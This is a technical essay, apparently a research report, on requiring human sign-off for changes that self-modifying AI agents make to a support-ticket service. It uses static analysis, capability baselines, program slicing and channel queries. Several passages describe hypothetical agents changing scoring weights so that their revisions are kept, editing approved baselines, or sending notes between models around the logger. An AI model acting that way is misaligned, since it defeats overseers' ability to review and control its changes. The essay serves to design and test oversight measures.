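Supporters of standards can reply that 50.59 makes the operator record its reasons, so an inspector can challenge them. That is a real protection, but it came too late at San Onofre and would be hard to reproduce at the speed of AI development. At 30,000 changes a day, a 24-month report would have to describe about 22 million changes.

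The objection seems to be a good reason not to let the author of a change apply the standard, but a company can keep the standard and have someone else apply it.

### A list, a general clause and a periodic review

A hybrid rule for the ticket service might read:

> A change needs sign-off if it meets a listed trigger. It also needs sign-off if anyone other than its author has reason to think it could make a harm on the company's harm list noticeably more likely or more serious, or cause a different kind of harm. At least every three months, a named person compares everything the system can now do with what it could do when a person last approved it as a whole.

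The harm list takes the place of the nuclear operator's safety report, and the company could write a first version in an afternoon. It might include a customer's data reaching the wrong person, mail going to thousands of people by mistake, and staff being unable to stop the service. With that last entry on the list, deleting the pause button needs sign-off even though it meets none of the triggers. The bulk email skill also needs sign-off, provided the company treats a new skill as a change.

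The general clause can add changes to those that need sign-off, but it can't excuse a change that meets a trigger. This is the main difference from San Onofre, where the operator used a standard to conclude that it needed no approval. Under the hybrid rule, an agent still has to wait for sign-off on a new outside service even if it argues persuasively that the service is harmless. "Noticeably" is no more precise than "minimal", but without some such word the clause would require sign-off for almost every change. The vagueness matters less here because the listed triggers still apply if people read the word too narrowly.

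Harmless changes that meet a trigger, such as the mail provider's new address, will still have to wait for sign-off. For these, the company can borrow the FDA's approach and approve a plan once. The plan would let the provider change its address without further sign-off if its identity, the permissions and the data stay the same.

Nobody can apply the general clause by hand to 30,000 changes a day, so a separate AI model would have to make the first pass. It could take account of several small worries about the same change. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores π₁, π₂ and so on from different policies into one:

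*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Five policies that each give a score of 0.2 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A change that no single policy would stop can therefore be sent to a person for sign-off. The formula gives a true probability only if the policies are independent, and two policies that react to the same email would count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies could block much legitimate work in this way. They recommend running a new policy for a while in a mode that only records what it would have stopped.

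The model will also miss things, and a small spot check won't reveal how many. If it wrongly passes one change in every 1,000, or about 30 a day, a person who reads 50 of the passed changes at random has only a 5% chance of finding a mistake. She would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. She would do better to concentrate on changes that the model came close to stopping, and to test the model with planted harmful changes.

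The periodic review is meant to catch small changes that add up. It compares the agent's current capabilities with the last set that a person approved as a whole, so ten increases of 5% appear as one increase of 63%, and two edits worth 0.2 each appear as one worth 0.4. As a related check, Roitman recommends regularly testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks and looking into recent skills if its performance falls. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't catch the invoice problem, because the service does its ordinary work just as well as before.

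The reviewer should start from the harm list and ask how the system could now cause each harm, rather than read the baseline row by row, since each row was acceptable when somebody approved it. Asking how a customer's data could reach the wrong person, for example, leads fairly directly to the combination of order lookups, attachments and unverified addresses. She may still miss it, but she has a much better chance of noticing it than someone who sees only the request for attachments.

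This review comes too late to count as sign-off, because the combination may have existed for up to three months before she finds it. She can then require the service to verify addresses, or withdraw one of the permissions. Withdrawing a permission may be difficult if other features now rely on it, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* lists how to revoke permissions as dependencies change among its unsolved problems. The paper also notes that undoing a change reverses only the effects that the recovery system covers. The company can restore last month's code, but it can't get back invoices already sent to a stranger. For capabilities with irreversible effects, such as sending attachments or paying refunds, the company should probably check for dangerous combinations before it approves a change, and accept the delay.

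## The case for finding triggers by static analysis

To look for dangerous combinations, the company first has to know what each change lets the system do. It could ask the agent that wrote the change, observe the change running in a test environment, or use static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it. The argument for static analysis is that authors leave things out of their descriptions, and a test run shows only what happened during the test.

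### What authors leave out

The title "Support for more languages" is accurate, but it doesn't mention the new weights or the unrecorded queue. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such gaps in 23,247 changes that five AI agents proposed to public projects. A simple formula flagged 406 (1.7%) as a poor match for their descriptions, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. Annotators also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming work the agent hadn't done, which matters little for sign-off, but 22.0% understated the change.

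*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits, which is consistent with 1.7% of descriptions being poor. But even if only 0.4% were poor, a company with 30,000 changes a day would get 120 poor descriptions daily, and it couldn't tell from the descriptions which ones hid a new capability.

The record is worse for agent skills. Developers can list tools that a skill may use without asking the user each time. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the contents of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Only 770 skills listed anything, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The figure was 88% on one marketplace and 31% on the other. Developers most often left out running shell commands and using the network. These omissions aren't quite evidence of bad faith, since the list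 is optional and officially exists to skip confirmation prompts, not to describe everything the skill can reach. The format also has no term for reading passwords or other credentials. Three of the paper's five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner used in the study, and no third party has evaluated the scanner.

Tool servers have a similar problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of the 17,030 tools that had a description, 1,907 behaved differently from it. About a quarter of those, roughly 470 tools, had undeclared side effects. In one illustration, a weather tool also saves the user's query and reports it to an analytics service. Shi and colleagues note that this can happen innocently when a developer changes the code and forgets to update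 the description.

### Repeatable, cheap and early

An ordinary static analyser follows fixed steps, so the same code gives the same result each time, provided the company doesn't change the tool's version or settings. An auditor can rerun the analysis a year later and check what the approver saw. AI reviewers are less consistent. Pandey and colleagues relied mainly on a language model to read the skills. When they rescanned 89 of them, the verdict on whether a skill was malicious stayed the same 84% of the time.

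Analysis is also fast enough to run on every change. *Mir* (2020), a system that works out which permissions JavaScript packages need, analysed 986 packages in 42 minutes, or about 2.5 seconds each. At that speed, one computer could analyse 30,000 changes in 21 hours. Large programs take longer, but even if every analysis took five minutes, the company would need about 104 computers running all day, which is much easier to arrange than 300 people reading code.

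Finally, the analysis can finish before the change takes effect, as sign-off requires. Test runs can happen beforehand too, but they show only the code that runs during the test. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the skills once in an isolated environment. Their reading of the files suggested that half the skills could run shell commands, but they saw only about one in twelve do so. The ticket service might contact the translation company only when a Portuguese ticket arrives, so a test with only English tickets would miss the connection.

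### From program text to a set of capabilities

Searching a program's text for suspicious words works badly. A search for "post" finds a comment about postage and misses a network call with another name. An analyser therefore first parses the text into a *syntax tree*, a structured outline of the program. In the tree, the line `send(translate(ticket.text))` becomes a call to `send` that contains a call to `translate`, which contains the ticket's text. A comment never appears as a call, whatever words it contains.

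The analyser then builds a call graph by drawing an arrow from each function to every function it can call, including those in libraries. In the ticket service, `draft_reply` calls `to_english`, which calls a function in the translation company's library, which calls the standard function for sending a web request. Some arrows are harder to draw because the code may call whatever function a variable holds, so the analyser has to work out which functions that could be and draw an arrow to each. The graph will include some calls that never happen, which is safer than missing real ones.

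A program can affect the outside world only through a limited number of basic operations, such as opening a file, sending a web request or starting another program. People label these operations once for each programming language. The analyser then carries the labels backwards along the arrows, from each function to the ones that call it. The function that sends web requests has the label "network", so the translation library gets that label, then `to_english`, then `draft_reply`, while a library that only formats dates gets none. The analyser stops when no function gains a new label.

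The *capability set* of a version is everything that its reachable functions can do:

*C*(*v*) = the union of *L*(*f*) over every function *f* in *R*(*v*)

Here *R*(*v*) is the set of functions that can run in version *v*, counting those in its libraries, and *L*(*f*) is the set of labels on function *f*. If *A* is the approved set, a new version meets the trigger when

*C*(*v*) \ *A* ≠ ∅

The backslash means "remove everything that is also in *A*", and ∅ is the empty set, so a person has to approve the change if anything is left over.

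The comparison should use the approved set of capabilities, not yesterday's version. Otherwise, a capability that gets in by mistake becomes part of the baseline the next day, and the check won't flag it again.

The labels also have to be specific enough to distinguish new capabilities from approved ones. Suppose the approved set is {network, files} because the service already sends mail and reads attachments. The translation revision also needs only {network, files}, so it passes. If each label instead gives a host and an operation, the revision adds the label (translation company, translate text), and the analyser stops it.

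### Capslock

Capslock, an open-source tool from Google, does this kind of analysis for Go programs. Google (2024) lists 13 categories of capability, including reading or changing files, using the network, starting other programs, and reading or changing the state of the system. A few categories mark code that Capslock can't analyze, such as calls into code written in another language. A cautious company would treat a new entry in one of those categories as a capability that needs sign-off.

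Google labels whole packages first and then corrects individual functions. For example, everything in Go's operating-system package has the general label "operating system", except the function for changing a file's owner, which is labelled "files". Google can also mark a function as safe, which ends the search at that point. A mistaken "safe" label would hide everything the function calls, so agents should not be able to edit the labels.

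Capslock follows calls from a project through its direct and indirect dependencies to the standard library. To decide where an ambiguous call could go, it tracks which types of value can reach each variable. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* describes malicious code from a 2022 attack, in which one small start-up function had capabilities in six categories. The function sent out environment variables, which often contain passwords, and ran commands from a remote machine. The project's website claims that a human reviewer would catch this immediately. That seems right if the reviewer sees the list of capabilities, but much less certain if she has to find the function among thousands of lines.

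A new version of a program can be compared with an earlier revision or with an approved baseline. Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) lists the capabilities a project gained between two revisions. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a separate tool built on Capslock, is closer to a sign-off rule because it keeps an approved baseline in a file beside the code. If a revision adds a capability, the automated build fails and the developer sees the chain of calls that added it. In the documentation's example, an application gains the ability to start other programs because it calls a function that resizes images.

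The ticket company would have to change capcheck's sample configuration, which ignores file and network access because git-pkgs considers them too noisy for most projects. Ignoring them would switch off the dependency trigger. A developer accepts a new capability by running an update command and saving the new baseline. The maintenance agent could do the same, so the company should keep the baseline and the configuration with the scoring weights, where the agent can't write to them. The company also has to set the same target operating system for every analysis, because the results differ between, say, a Mac and a Linux machine.

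Capcheck's strict mode might help with the deleted pause button. In this mode, the build also fails when a capability disappears, and the tool accepts custom labels. If someone at the company thought to label the function that pauses outgoing mail, a revision that removed the last route to it should fail.

Google publishes Capslock results for public Go packages on its website deps.dev. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that less than 2% of version updates add a capability. If that rate applied to 30,000 changes a day, people would have up to 600 reports to read. At five minutes each, this would take 50 hours, which is a day's work for six or seven people. The share of individual changes that add a capability is probably lower, because a version update usually bundles many changes, but a company's own code may behave differently from public libraries.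 The share would be higher with finer labels that include hosts and operations.

They also found that 9% of Go packages can start other programs through something they depend on. A reviewer who reads only a package's own code would not see this.

### Tools for JavaScript and Python

Much of the earlier work concerns JavaScript, whose developers often depend on hundreds of small packages and install updates automatically. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed four permissions: network, files, processes, and "all" for code that can rewrite other code. Developers declare what a package needs, and software blocks it from using anything else. If an update changes the package's permissions, its users must approve again. Ferreira and colleagues found that this design could protect 31.9% of the packages in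 npm, the main JavaScript repository, because many only do simple computation. They also observed that permission changes are rare and suspicious, which fits Google's later figure for Go.

*You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (Ohm, Pohl and Boes, 2023) describes a tool that doesn't require developers to declare anything. It reads the syntax trees of a trusted version and records which built-in modules and global objects each package uses. After an update, it replaces anything not on the record with a harmless dummy. In a test that used the last harmless version of each package as the baseline, the tool blocked 9 of 10 real past attacks, though that is a small sample. The design has no approver, so a legitimate new feature would fail to work, whereas a trigger would hold it until somebody approved it.

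Python is harder to analyse because programs can change so much about themselves while running, but the tools have improved. *CPyGraph* (2026) builds call graphs for Python, along with graphs of which statements determine whether others run. It finished analysing 2,462 of 2,500 real packages. Python packages also often contain compiled code in other languages, which a call graph of the Python alone doesn't cover. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) joined call graphs of the Python and the compiled code, then searched for known security flaws in bundled libraries that the Python code could reach. It found 39 affected packages, which together have more than 47 million downloads a month.

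### Analysing agents' tools and skills

Several recent projects apply these methods to the tools agents use. Shi and colleagues combined syntax-tree analysis with a language model. Their software finds the function behind each tool and follows calls up to three levels deep within the project. It also identifies sensitive operations and, where it can, the addresses or file names they use. A model then compares the collected code with the tool's description. The company could combine code analysis with a model in a similar way to fill in the "operation" part of a baseline row, because a call graph can show that the service contacts the translation company but not whether it is translating text or storing it.

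*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched tool servers for a narrower fault, in which text chosen by a model can reach a risky operation such as running code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reported 663 capabilities in 491 samples from a benchmark of malicious tools. But in another test, the paper's static analysis missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, so a company should check that its analyser handles every language its agents write.

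*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It compares the capabilities a skill declares with those an analyser infers, and proves that if the inferred set stays within the declared set, no run of the skill can go beyond what its author declared. The first step of the proof is that the inferred set includes everything the skill could do, and the second is that the declared set includes everything in the inferred set. The second step is easy to check, but the first is difficult, and the paper concedes that skills that build web addresses or commands while running may need other methods.

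### Allow-lists of modules

A company can enforce a simpler rule using only the syntax tree. It writes an *allow-list* of the modules (ready-made units of code) that agents may import, and software rejects any revision whose tree contains another import. The check doesn't need a call graph, because people have already approved the allowed modules.

*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) recommends static analysis for a system much like the ticket service. The system helps with technical support at Adobe, and after each session it can revise its own instructions and write new tools. Costa suggests parsing each new tool and letting it import only certain modules, such as those for mathematics and reading structured data. Software would block modules that open network connections or start programs, commands that run text as code, and file access outside approved helper functions.

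Costa did not test the recommendation, which appears in a list of improvements for production use. The prototype searched for forbidden strings such as "sudo", "curl" and "wget". Searching for those strings would miss a tool that opened a connection with Python's socket module and reject a harmless tool with "curl" in a comment. Costa reports that the system let him handle four to five times as many tickets an hour, but that figure comes from one engineer's own work and doesn't show whether an allow-list would have stopped a harmful tool.

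The closest test of Costa's idea is by Ohm and colleagues, who also derived a list of permitted modules from syntax trees. They built the list from a trusted version of each package and enforced it while the program ran, so their result gives the idea some support but does not settle it.

An allow-list of imports would probably be worth having for the ticket service. It would stop the revision if the translation company's library were a new import, and a person could then decide whether to add the library to the list. But it would miss the other two changes, since new weights don't require a new import and the service may already use queues.

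### The dependency query

For the dependency trigger, the analyser has to produce the four-part rows of the baseline. It uses the call graph to find every reachable network call, then uses *data-flow analysis*, which follows values instead of calls, to find the host and the data. It finds the host by tracing the address in the call back to where the program sets it, perhaps in a configuration file. It finds the data by tracing ticket text forwards to the calls that the text can reach.

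If the analyser can't determine the host, it should record "any host", which won't match an approved row. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for agent skills, likewise recommends that network permissions ideally name the domains or endpoint types a skill may contact.

Permissions are harder to analyse because they often exist only in the mail provider's account settings. The company can keep a copy of those settings with the code and apply them automatically from that copy. Widening a permission then requires revising the copy, and the analyser can compare that revision with the baseline like any other.

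### The scoring query

For scoring, the company needs to know which statements could affect a decision. *Program slicing* answers this by starting from the decision and working backwards. Here is a simplified routine that decides whether to keep a revision, using one test ticket:

```
1  hours = closed_at - opened_at
2  speed = max(0, 100 - 4 * hours)
3  accuracy = judge(ticket, reply)
4  score = 0.8 * accuracy + 0.2 * speed
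5  print(score)
6  if score >= 70:
7      keep(revision)
```

Line 7 runs only if the test on line 6 succeeds, which is a *control dependence*. Line 6 uses the score from line 4, which is a *data dependence*. Line 4 uses the results of lines 2 and 3, and line 2 uses the result of line 1. The slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nothing depends on line 5, so an agent can change what the program prints without sign-off. It needs sign-off to change the 0.2 on line 4 or the 70 on line 6.

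The slice extends beyond the routine to the code and prompt of the judge on line 3, and to any code that writes `closed_at`. The analyser would therefore catch the feature that closes tickets after a day of silence. Because the service stores closing times in a database, the company has to configure the analyser to connect the function that writes them with line 1, which later reads them.

Working backwards also leads from `reply` to the drafting agent, and from there to most of the service. If the slice included all of that code, every improvement to the replies would need sign-off. The analyser should therefore stop at `reply`, because the trigger concerns the score that the same work would receive. It should continue past `closed_at`, which is a record about the work rather than part of it.

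An edit within the slice doesn't always change a score. For example, an agent might rename `speed` or rearrange the formula on line 4. The software can ignore renamed variables. For other edits, the company can rescore old replies and attach the results.

### The channel query

The analyser can also trace text from one model to another. The company labels every place where the program receives output from a model or sends input to one. The analyser then looks for a path from one model's output to another's input that bypasses the logging function.

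This is easiest if a single function, say `send_logged`, logs the note and then delivers it. The analyser can delete `send_logged` from its map of data flows and check whether the sorting agent's output still reaches the drafting agent. If it does, some route bypasses the log. The check is harder if the program logs the note in one place and delivers it in another, because the analyser must then confirm that both happen every time, with the same text.

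The analyser needs the same help with queues and shared files as with the database. It has to match the code that puts notes in a queue with the code that takes them out, usually by the queue's name. Tool servers are harder still. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that developers register tools in many different ways, so an analyser built for ordinary web services often doesn't recognise where a tool's code begins.

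The query shows only that messages pass through the logger. The company has to check separately whether the record is complete, lasts a year and makes sense to a person.

### The ticket-service revision

When the maintenance agent submits "Support for more languages", the software runs all three queries and gives the approver a report like this:

```
"Support for more languages"
WAITING FOR SIGN-OFF: 3 triggers met

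1. NEW EXTERNAL DEPENDENCY
   Host:        translation company (not in baseline)
   Operation:   translate text
   Permission:  translation only
   Data:        ticket text, card-number filter not applied
   Call path:   draft_reply > to_english
                > translation library > web request

2. CHANGE TO SCORING LOGIC
   Edited:      weights on line 4 of the scoring routine
                accuracy 0.8 to 0.5, speed 0.2 to 0.5
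   Affects:     decision to keep a revision (line 6)
   Rescoring:   old version, old scorer    60
                new version, old scorer    61
                old version, new scorer    60
                new version, new scorer    75

3. UNLOGGED CHANNEL BETWEEN AI SYSTEMS
   From:        sorting agent's output
   Through:     queue "notes"
   To:          drafting agent's prompt
   Logger:      not on this path
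```

Only the title depends on what the agent chose to mention. The rescoring figures come from a separate test run, since static analysis can't produce them, and the rest comes from the code, the settings and the baseline.

The line about card numbers comes from a search for any path from ticket text to the translation company that avoids the filter. This is the channel query with the filter in place of the logger. The approver might not have thought to ask whether such a path exists, and the agent's tests would pass even if it did.

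She can now decide on each part separately. She might accept the translation service once the agent applies the filter, refuse the new weights because the service has improved by only one point under the old scorer, and ask the agent to connect the queue to the logger. The agent resubmits, the software reruns the queries, and only the translation service is left for her to approve. Once she approves it, its row goes into the baseline.

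The same kind of search can catch some dangerous combinations, such as the three approved features that exposed customers' invoices. The company could search for any path from order records to an outgoing email that takes its address from the ticket, excluding paths that pass through a function that checks the address belongs to the customer. The search would find nothing after the first two features and would find a path when an agent submitted the third. The company has to think of this search only once, and it then runs on every change. Pandey and colleagues suggest something similar for marketplaces. Of their 6,309 skills, 397 could both read credentials and use the network, which they considered few enough to review by hand.

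## What static analysis misses, and what can be added

The approver's report on "Support for more languages" depends on the accuracy of the call graph behind it. If the graph lacks the arrow from `draft_reply` to `to_english`, the report omits the translation company, and she sees two triggers instead of three. Better tools will miss fewer arrows, but there is a proof that no tool can be right about every program.

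### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, not the wording of its text. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can take any program at all and always work out, in a finite time, whether it has the property. "Contacts a host that is not in the baseline" is a property of this kind. (Rice's own version concerns the results a program computes, but the argument is the same for network connections.)

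The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose somebody nevertheless had a perfect checker for new hosts. Take any program *P* and any input *i*, and write a new program *T* with two steps:

```
1  run P on input i, with no network access
2  connect to a host that is not in the baseline
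```

*T* reaches step 2 only if *P* stops on *i*. The checker reads *T* without running it, and must answer "yes" if *P* stops and "no" if *P* runs forever. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyze. For example, a library that formats dates and contains no network call is easy to clear.

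An analyser can also eliminate one kind of error if it allows the other. It can flag every program it can't prove harmless. It would then always flag *T*, which is a false positive if *P* never stops, but it would never let a new host through. Researchers call an analysis *sound* if it misses nothing. The analyser can instead flag only programs it can prove harmful, which produces no false positives but an unknown number of false negatives. A sign-off rule should lean towards flagging too much, because a needless flag takes a few minutes to review, while a missed one lets in a capability that nobody has approved.

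Another option is to restrict agents to a language so simple that an exact answer may be possible for every program they write. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. Software can always determine whether a file imports a certain module, or whether anyone has edited the scoring weights. Allow-lists and locked files depend on such questions, which is a large part of their appeal.

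### Where the code doesn't settle the answer

Most analysers produce both false positives and false negatives. An analyser that assumed the worst about every unclear call would flag nearly everything, so developers leave some of these calls out of the analysis.

Many of the calls that static analysis misses are to functions the program chooses while it runs. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example from OPAL, an analyser for Java. When a program loads a component by name, OPAL can follow the call if the name is written out in it, but drops the call without warning if the name is in a variable. The problem is worse when the code isn't in the repository, as with a plug-in that the service downloads at startup or a script that an agent writes and immediately runs.

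*AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that security failures often come from system configuration, authentication and infrastructure, which tools that read source code cannot observe. Keeping settings with the code helps for the ticket company's own settings, but not for the translation company's servers.

The most serious gap for agents is prompts and model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour). An analyser can't predict what a model will write, so it has to treat the model as able to return any text and reach every tool the program offers it, whatever the prompt says. This gives an upper limit on what the agent can do, which is useful when the agent's tools are narrow. If the sorting agent's only tool puts a label on a ticket, no prompt or new model will let it send mail.

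The maintenance agent has a command line, so the upper limit on its capabilities is whatever its machine permits. Suppose someone adds a sentence to its prompt: "If you cannot read a ticket, find a translation site and use it." The agent will now send customers' text to a third party, but the capability set *C*(*v*) has not changed, so *C*(*v*) \ *A* is still empty. The same can happen when the company moves to a better model. The old model may have tried to use such a site and failed, while the new one succeeds with the same code and prompt.

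The company can at least record these changes. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) proposes provenance standards that track models, prompts and datasets, much as a "software bill of materials" lists the components of a program. With such a record, software can detect that the prompt or the model has changed, but it can't predict what the agent will do differently.

### How much analysers miss

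Researchers usually test a call graph by running the program and recording which functions call which. *Recall* is the share of real calls that the graph contains, so low recall leads to false negatives. *Precision* is the share of calls in the graph that are real, so low precision leads to false positives.

The older figures for Python vary a good deal. *PyCG* (2021) compared its graphs with ones that people had drawn by hand. Over 98% of the calls it reported were real, but on average it found only 69.9% of the real calls. *NoCFG* (2021) used a method that should have missed nothing, but it reached only 89% recall on five projects because it didn't support calls that a program makes by looking up a name. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) ran the tests of 39 projects and found just 49% of the observed calls in PyCG's graphs. Most of the missing functions matter little for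 sign-off, since 59% were built-in operations, such as trimming spaces from text, and about 12% were mismatched names.

*Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) raised average recall on 36 JavaScript projects from 75.9% to 88.1% by adding a step that executes parts of the program approximately. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, 2025) still described the existing methods for JavaScript as "neither sound nor complete".

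The most recent results, from autumn 2026, conflict. *CPyGraph* found every expected call in its own set of 201 small Python programs, with 98.9% precision in its most careful mode. On PyCG's independent set of 112 small programs, it missed no calls in 103. These programs are designed to test language features one at a time. The trial on 2,500 real packages measured whether the analysis finished and how efficiently, not how many calls it found.

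Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured how often functions run even though an analyser finds no route to them, which is closer to what a sign-off rule depends on. They built call graphs with Joern, an open-source analyser, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 functions that Joern's graph marked as unreachable did run. In Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains of websites, 19 of 24 did. The newest release of Joern classified the functions the same way.

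The researchers chose these two small programs because Joern's graph disagreed with a graph drawn by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about Python programs in general. The reason for the errors probably applies more widely. A missing arrow cuts off everything below it, so a graph can have fairly high recall and still lose half the program. Four missing arrows in asciinema accounted for 50 of the 113 functions, because the program registers each of its commands as a value and later runs whichever one the user asked for.

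The lost functions included the code behind five of the six findings that a separate security scanner had raised in the two programs. Joern's graph marked this code as unreachable, but it ran in all five cases. Some of it uploads data over the network, and some had been flagged for the way it runs operating-system commands. The dependency trigger and a list of program-starting functions are meant to catch these capabilities.

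None of these figures describes Capslock, which analyses Go. Go fixes each variable's type in advance, which makes many such calls easier to resolve. A company whose agents write Python or JavaScript has more reason to worry.

Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities give some idea of the error rates at later stages. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a 2026 study by Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, who measured a 92.0% false-positive rate for scanners that only compare version numbers with a list of known flaws. Checking whether the program used the flawed functions removed 61.9% of those false positives. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also cite SōjiTantei, a 2022 tool that looks for routes to vulnerable code in JavaScript packages. Its false-negative rate was 47.6% when compared with a manual check.

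### How many false alarms developers accept

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes Google's practice as of January 2018. Google's first attempts at static analysis used FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. During a special week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640. Google later showed the warnings during code review but stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had led engineers to distrust the tool.

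Google then allowed up to 10% "effective false positives" from checks that appear during code review, and none from checks that stop the build. An effective false positive is any warning after which the developer takes no positive action, even if the warning was correct. If reviewers click "Not useful" too often, Google switches the check off until its author improves it. The system analysed about 50,000 changes a day, more than Anthropic's 30,000, but its checks were fairly simple. At that time, Google had no infrastructure to follow calls through a whole program at that scale.

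Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, reported a more recent false-positive rate of 3.2% among the more than 137 million issues on which its users gave feedback in 2025. This is the vendor's own figure, and it isn't directly comparable with Google's limit, because Google also counts an issue against the tool when a user ignores it without comment.

Google's definition doesn't suit sign-off very well either. An approver will often agree to a new service without asking for any change, and Google would count that as a false alarm even though the trigger correctly flagged the service. The better measure for a trigger is the share of flagged changes that meet its condition.

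That share can be low even when the analyser seems accurate. Suppose 300 of the day's 30,000 changes meet a trigger, and the analyser catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 270 changes correctly and 297 wrongly, so more than half the flags are false, and it misses 30 changes that meet a trigger. For only 10% of flags to be false, the analyser could wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the changes that don't meet a trigger.

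### Flagging or forbidding what the analyser can't resolve

A team can handle most of the gaps in static analysis of the code itself by requiring sign-off when the analyser can't tell what a newly added call does. This includes calls to unknown functions and to addresses that the analyser can't trace.

This requires the analyser to detect its own omissions, and many don't. Rafieian and colleagues built a system to supply the warnings. It compares a program's static graph with the calls the program makes when it runs. For each call missing from the graph, an AI agent proposes a cause. The system accepts the explanation only if three checks support it: a monitor that detects the pattern in the running program, a small test program that reproduces the omission, and a warning inserted at the responsible place in the analyser's own code. The warnings stay in the analyser and appear whenever a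 new program contains the same pattern.

In tests with three Java analysers, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the missing calls in programs that the system had not learned from. That is much better than no warning, but it still leaves 8% to 26% of the missing calls unflagged. The results also do not show how many extra flags an approver would get.

A simpler approach did worse. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski changed "not reachable" to "unknown" whenever something about a function suggested that the graph was incomplete around it, such as a name that Python reserves for special uses. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five security findings. The missing arrow was often several calls away, so nothing about the function itself could reveal it. They also couldn't tell whether the rule left correct verdicts unchanged,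 because so few were correct.

The company could go further and drop the call graph, assume that every function in the service and its libraries can run, and collect all their labels. This avoids errors about which function calls which, but it still misses code that arrives later. A new library would also need sign-off if it contained a network call anywhere, even in a part the service never uses. Many libraries contain one, so the approver would get many more requests.

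Forbidding unclear constructs is often better than flagging them. An agent can rewrite its code in a plainer style in a few minutes. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent their reports on 47 places where analysis failed, and it removed 30 of the problems without breaking the programs. Software can also enforce a ban exactly, because the ban is a rule about text, and can tell the agent what to write instead. That comes close to meeting Google's standard for checks that stop the build.

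This restriction makes code less flexible. The style that caused Joern's errors in asciinema is ordinary, sensible programming, and outside libraries use it freely, so the company can't ban it there without giving up the libraries. A strict ban would also stop agents from using tools, since the model names a tool and the program looks up the matching function while it runs. The company can make an exception for a fixed table of tools and have the analyser record a possible call to every function in it. If an agent adds a tool, the analyser can compare the changed table with the baseline.

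With such bans, an analyser can work well on code the company writes itself, but the bans don't help with prompts, model weights or a provider's servers.

### What the other methods can detect

The company can fill some of the gaps by having a language model read the change, monitoring network traffic and logs, and running the same tasks before and after the change to compare what the agent does.

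| Change | Code analysis | Model reading the change | Traffic and logs | Tests before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code picks a function at run time | May miss it | May work it out | Show a new host once the service contacts it | Reveal it if a test runs that code |
| Prompt sends the agent to new sites | Shows only that the text changed | Can interpret the new text | Show each site once the agent visits it | Reveal it if a task leads to a visit |
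| New model, same code and prompt | Shows a new version number at most | Has almost nothing to read | Show new activity once it happens | Give the best advance evidence |
| Translation company starts keeping texts | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it |

### Language models as reviewers

A model can read a prompt or a comment as well as code, and it can notice that a feature makes no sense for the product. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared three open-source models with Bandit, an ordinary scanner, on 224 Python files. Each model raised a fair number of false alarms, and the paper calls their accuracy "disastrously low". All three could run on a local server, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. According to CSIS, Anthropic's tool reportedly helped developers find over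 500 vulnerabilities that experts had missed in open-source code, but that count doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms or misses vulnerabilities.

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, is the most detailed account from a developer. Datadog, a software monitoring company, handles nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week, and its system uses a language model to classify each one as malicious or benign. Early prototypes had a false-positive rate of over 10%, and six months of work on the prompts and test data reduced it to 0.03%. At that rate, 30,000 changes a day would produce about nine false alarms.

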